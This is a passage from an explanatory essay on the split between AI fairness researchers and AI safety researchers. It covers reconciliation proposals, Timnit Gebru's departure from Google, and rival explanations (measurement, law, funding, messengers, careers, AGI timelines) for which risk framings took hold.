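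Prunkl and Whittlestone tried to identify what the two sides disagreed about. They suspected that the main tension was between working on harms that are certain and working on harms that are extreme. Moral views also matter, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future people, or whether the worst off should come first. So do factual beliefs about how fast AI will improve and whether early research can help. These differences do not divide people neatly into two camps. For example, someone who puts the worst off first may choose to work on fairness even if they expect AGI within ten years.

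Some evidence suggests that the camps were less separate than their spokespeople implied. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed about present-day risks accepted the alignment argument. But Roytburg and Miller found from co-authorship that fairness researchers still rarely worked with safety researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* calls this pattern "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each side acknowledges the other's concerns but pursues its own work. The two agendas for machine learning safety are examples, since they praised fairness research but left it to others.

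The calls for reconciliation came largely from Oxford and Cambridge centres that studied long-term risks, either alone or alongside nearer ones. These centres had more to gain from reconciliation than fairness researchers did, whose subject already had its own conferences. *Bridging the gap* (2021) made one of the more practical proposals. It borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. A requirement for outside audits, for example, could appeal both to someone worried about racial bias and to someone worried about deceptive machines.

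Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, suggested distinguishing people who build AI out of intellectual interest from people who want it to benefit society, instead of dividing them by near-term or long-term focus. This fits the published record rather well. Only two of the 100 influential papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned any possible negative effect, so the two factions had more in common with each other than with most of the influential papers in the field.

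### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind "Gender Shades", co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She, the linguist Emily Bender and others had written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices in their training text and their ability to produce fluent writing without understanding it. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work.

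More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, but Gebru did not return. Two months later Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for what it called breaches of its code of conduct. This outcome is hard to explain with Belfield's theory, published in 2020. Gebru was famous and difficult to replace, and almost as many colleagues protested as had protested Google's involvement in Project Maven. One difference may be that Google could give up a single military contract fairly easily, whereas language models were becoming central to its search engine.

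Many fairness researchers took the affair as confirmation that a company would not let its own staff criticise an important product. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes a later and broader version of this complaint from Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limit what researchers can say in computer science papers. "Gender Shades" is a counterexample, since Gebru was working at Microsoft when the paper criticised Microsoft's software. But that paper found a fault that engineers could correct, while the language model paper questioned whether companies should keep building ever larger models.

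The affair hardened positions, although Gebru's dispute was with Google's managers rather than with people who feared extinction, and the two research communities had quarrelled for years. Six months earlier, *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) had called the near-term and long-term divide a "sore and contentious point". The affair mainly reduced trust in company laboratories. Many of the best-known safety researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so some of the distrust fell on them. Gebru later founded an independent institute and became a leading critic of attempts to build AGI. No survey measured researchers' attitudes just before and after her departure, so nobody knows how many people it affected.

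### Six rival explanations

These accounts, and the researchers themselves, offer six main explanations for why some framings spread and others stalled: how easily researchers could measure a danger, scandals and the law, money, who delivered the warning, career incentives, and the belief that AGI was far away.

The availability of measurements is a strong explanation for which AI risks researchers wrote technical papers about. Belfield noted that experts persuade people more easily when they have respected data, and that such data existed for bias and for errors in machine learning systems. Measurement is a weaker explanation for opposition to autonomous weapons, since by Belfield's count 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed the letter against them when there were no figures on the harm they did, because hardly anyone had used them. Job loss doesn't fit well either. Few computer scientists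 took up the subject, even though Frey and Osborne gave it one of the most famous numbers in the debate. Measurement seems to matter for research when a conference reviewer can check the answer, but it matters much less for what people will sign.

Law and scandal explain much of the research on fairness, but law is more likely to have started it. Data miners published on discrimination in 2008 and the first fairness workshop met in 2014, both before the scandal over ProPublica's 2016 report on COMPAS. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), which compares machine learning with earlier research on educational and employment tests, cites a 1966 article on what the Civil Rights Act of 1964 meant for psychological testing in industry. Neither law nor scandal explains the research on adversarial examples, which began with a surprising laboratory result.

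Funding is easiest to link to the extinction framing. In 2015, $10 million from Elon Musk funded 37 teams, and in 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. That fund came too late to explain much about the period before ChatGPT, and it closed within the year when his exchange went bankrupt. When Bostrom's book was making headlines, his institute and MIRI each had a budget of only about $1 million a year. Companies funded work on fairness and robustness as well as on safety. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) sensibly concludes that financial interests contribute to the divide between ethics and safety, but that blaming them alone would be simplistic.

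In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two founders of deep learning and two of the most respected people in the field, began to warn publicly about extinction. There is no sign that they made the average researcher more afraid. When AI Impacts surveyed conference authors that October, respondents were if anything less worried than in 2022, although the new survey covered more conferences and a few months may be too short for people to change their minds. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that earlier warnings failed because they came from a philosopher, a car manufacturer and an "old-fashioned" textbook author.

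*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looks instead at the audience for safety arguments, and reports that the experts who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but it is equally possible that people who already worry seek them out.

There is less evidence on how careers shaped researchers' choice of topic. A student could publish more easily on adversarial examples than on off switches, and some of Gates's interviewees said they would need an incentive to switch topics. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) adds that journalists and investors influenced what researchers wrote, for instance by rewarding papers that compared software to a human brain. Reviewers and hiring committees probably mattered more than the press, since newspapers covered killer robots heavily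 and extinction still did not become the field's most popular subject. A better test would be to follow doctoral students who chose different topics and compare how many found academic jobs.

The reason researchers gave most readily for not working on AI safety, from Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars to the interviews of 2022, was that advanced AI was far off. This may well explain why few of them worked on the problem at any given time, but it doesn't explain well how opinion changed. Between 2016 and 2022, the surveys' forecast date for machines that could do every task better than people hardly moved, while support for more safety research rose sharply. In 2023 the forecast date became more than a decade earlier, but support barely changed. McCarthy's views don't fit this explanation well either, since he was optimistic about AI in 1972 and wanted to wait anyway.
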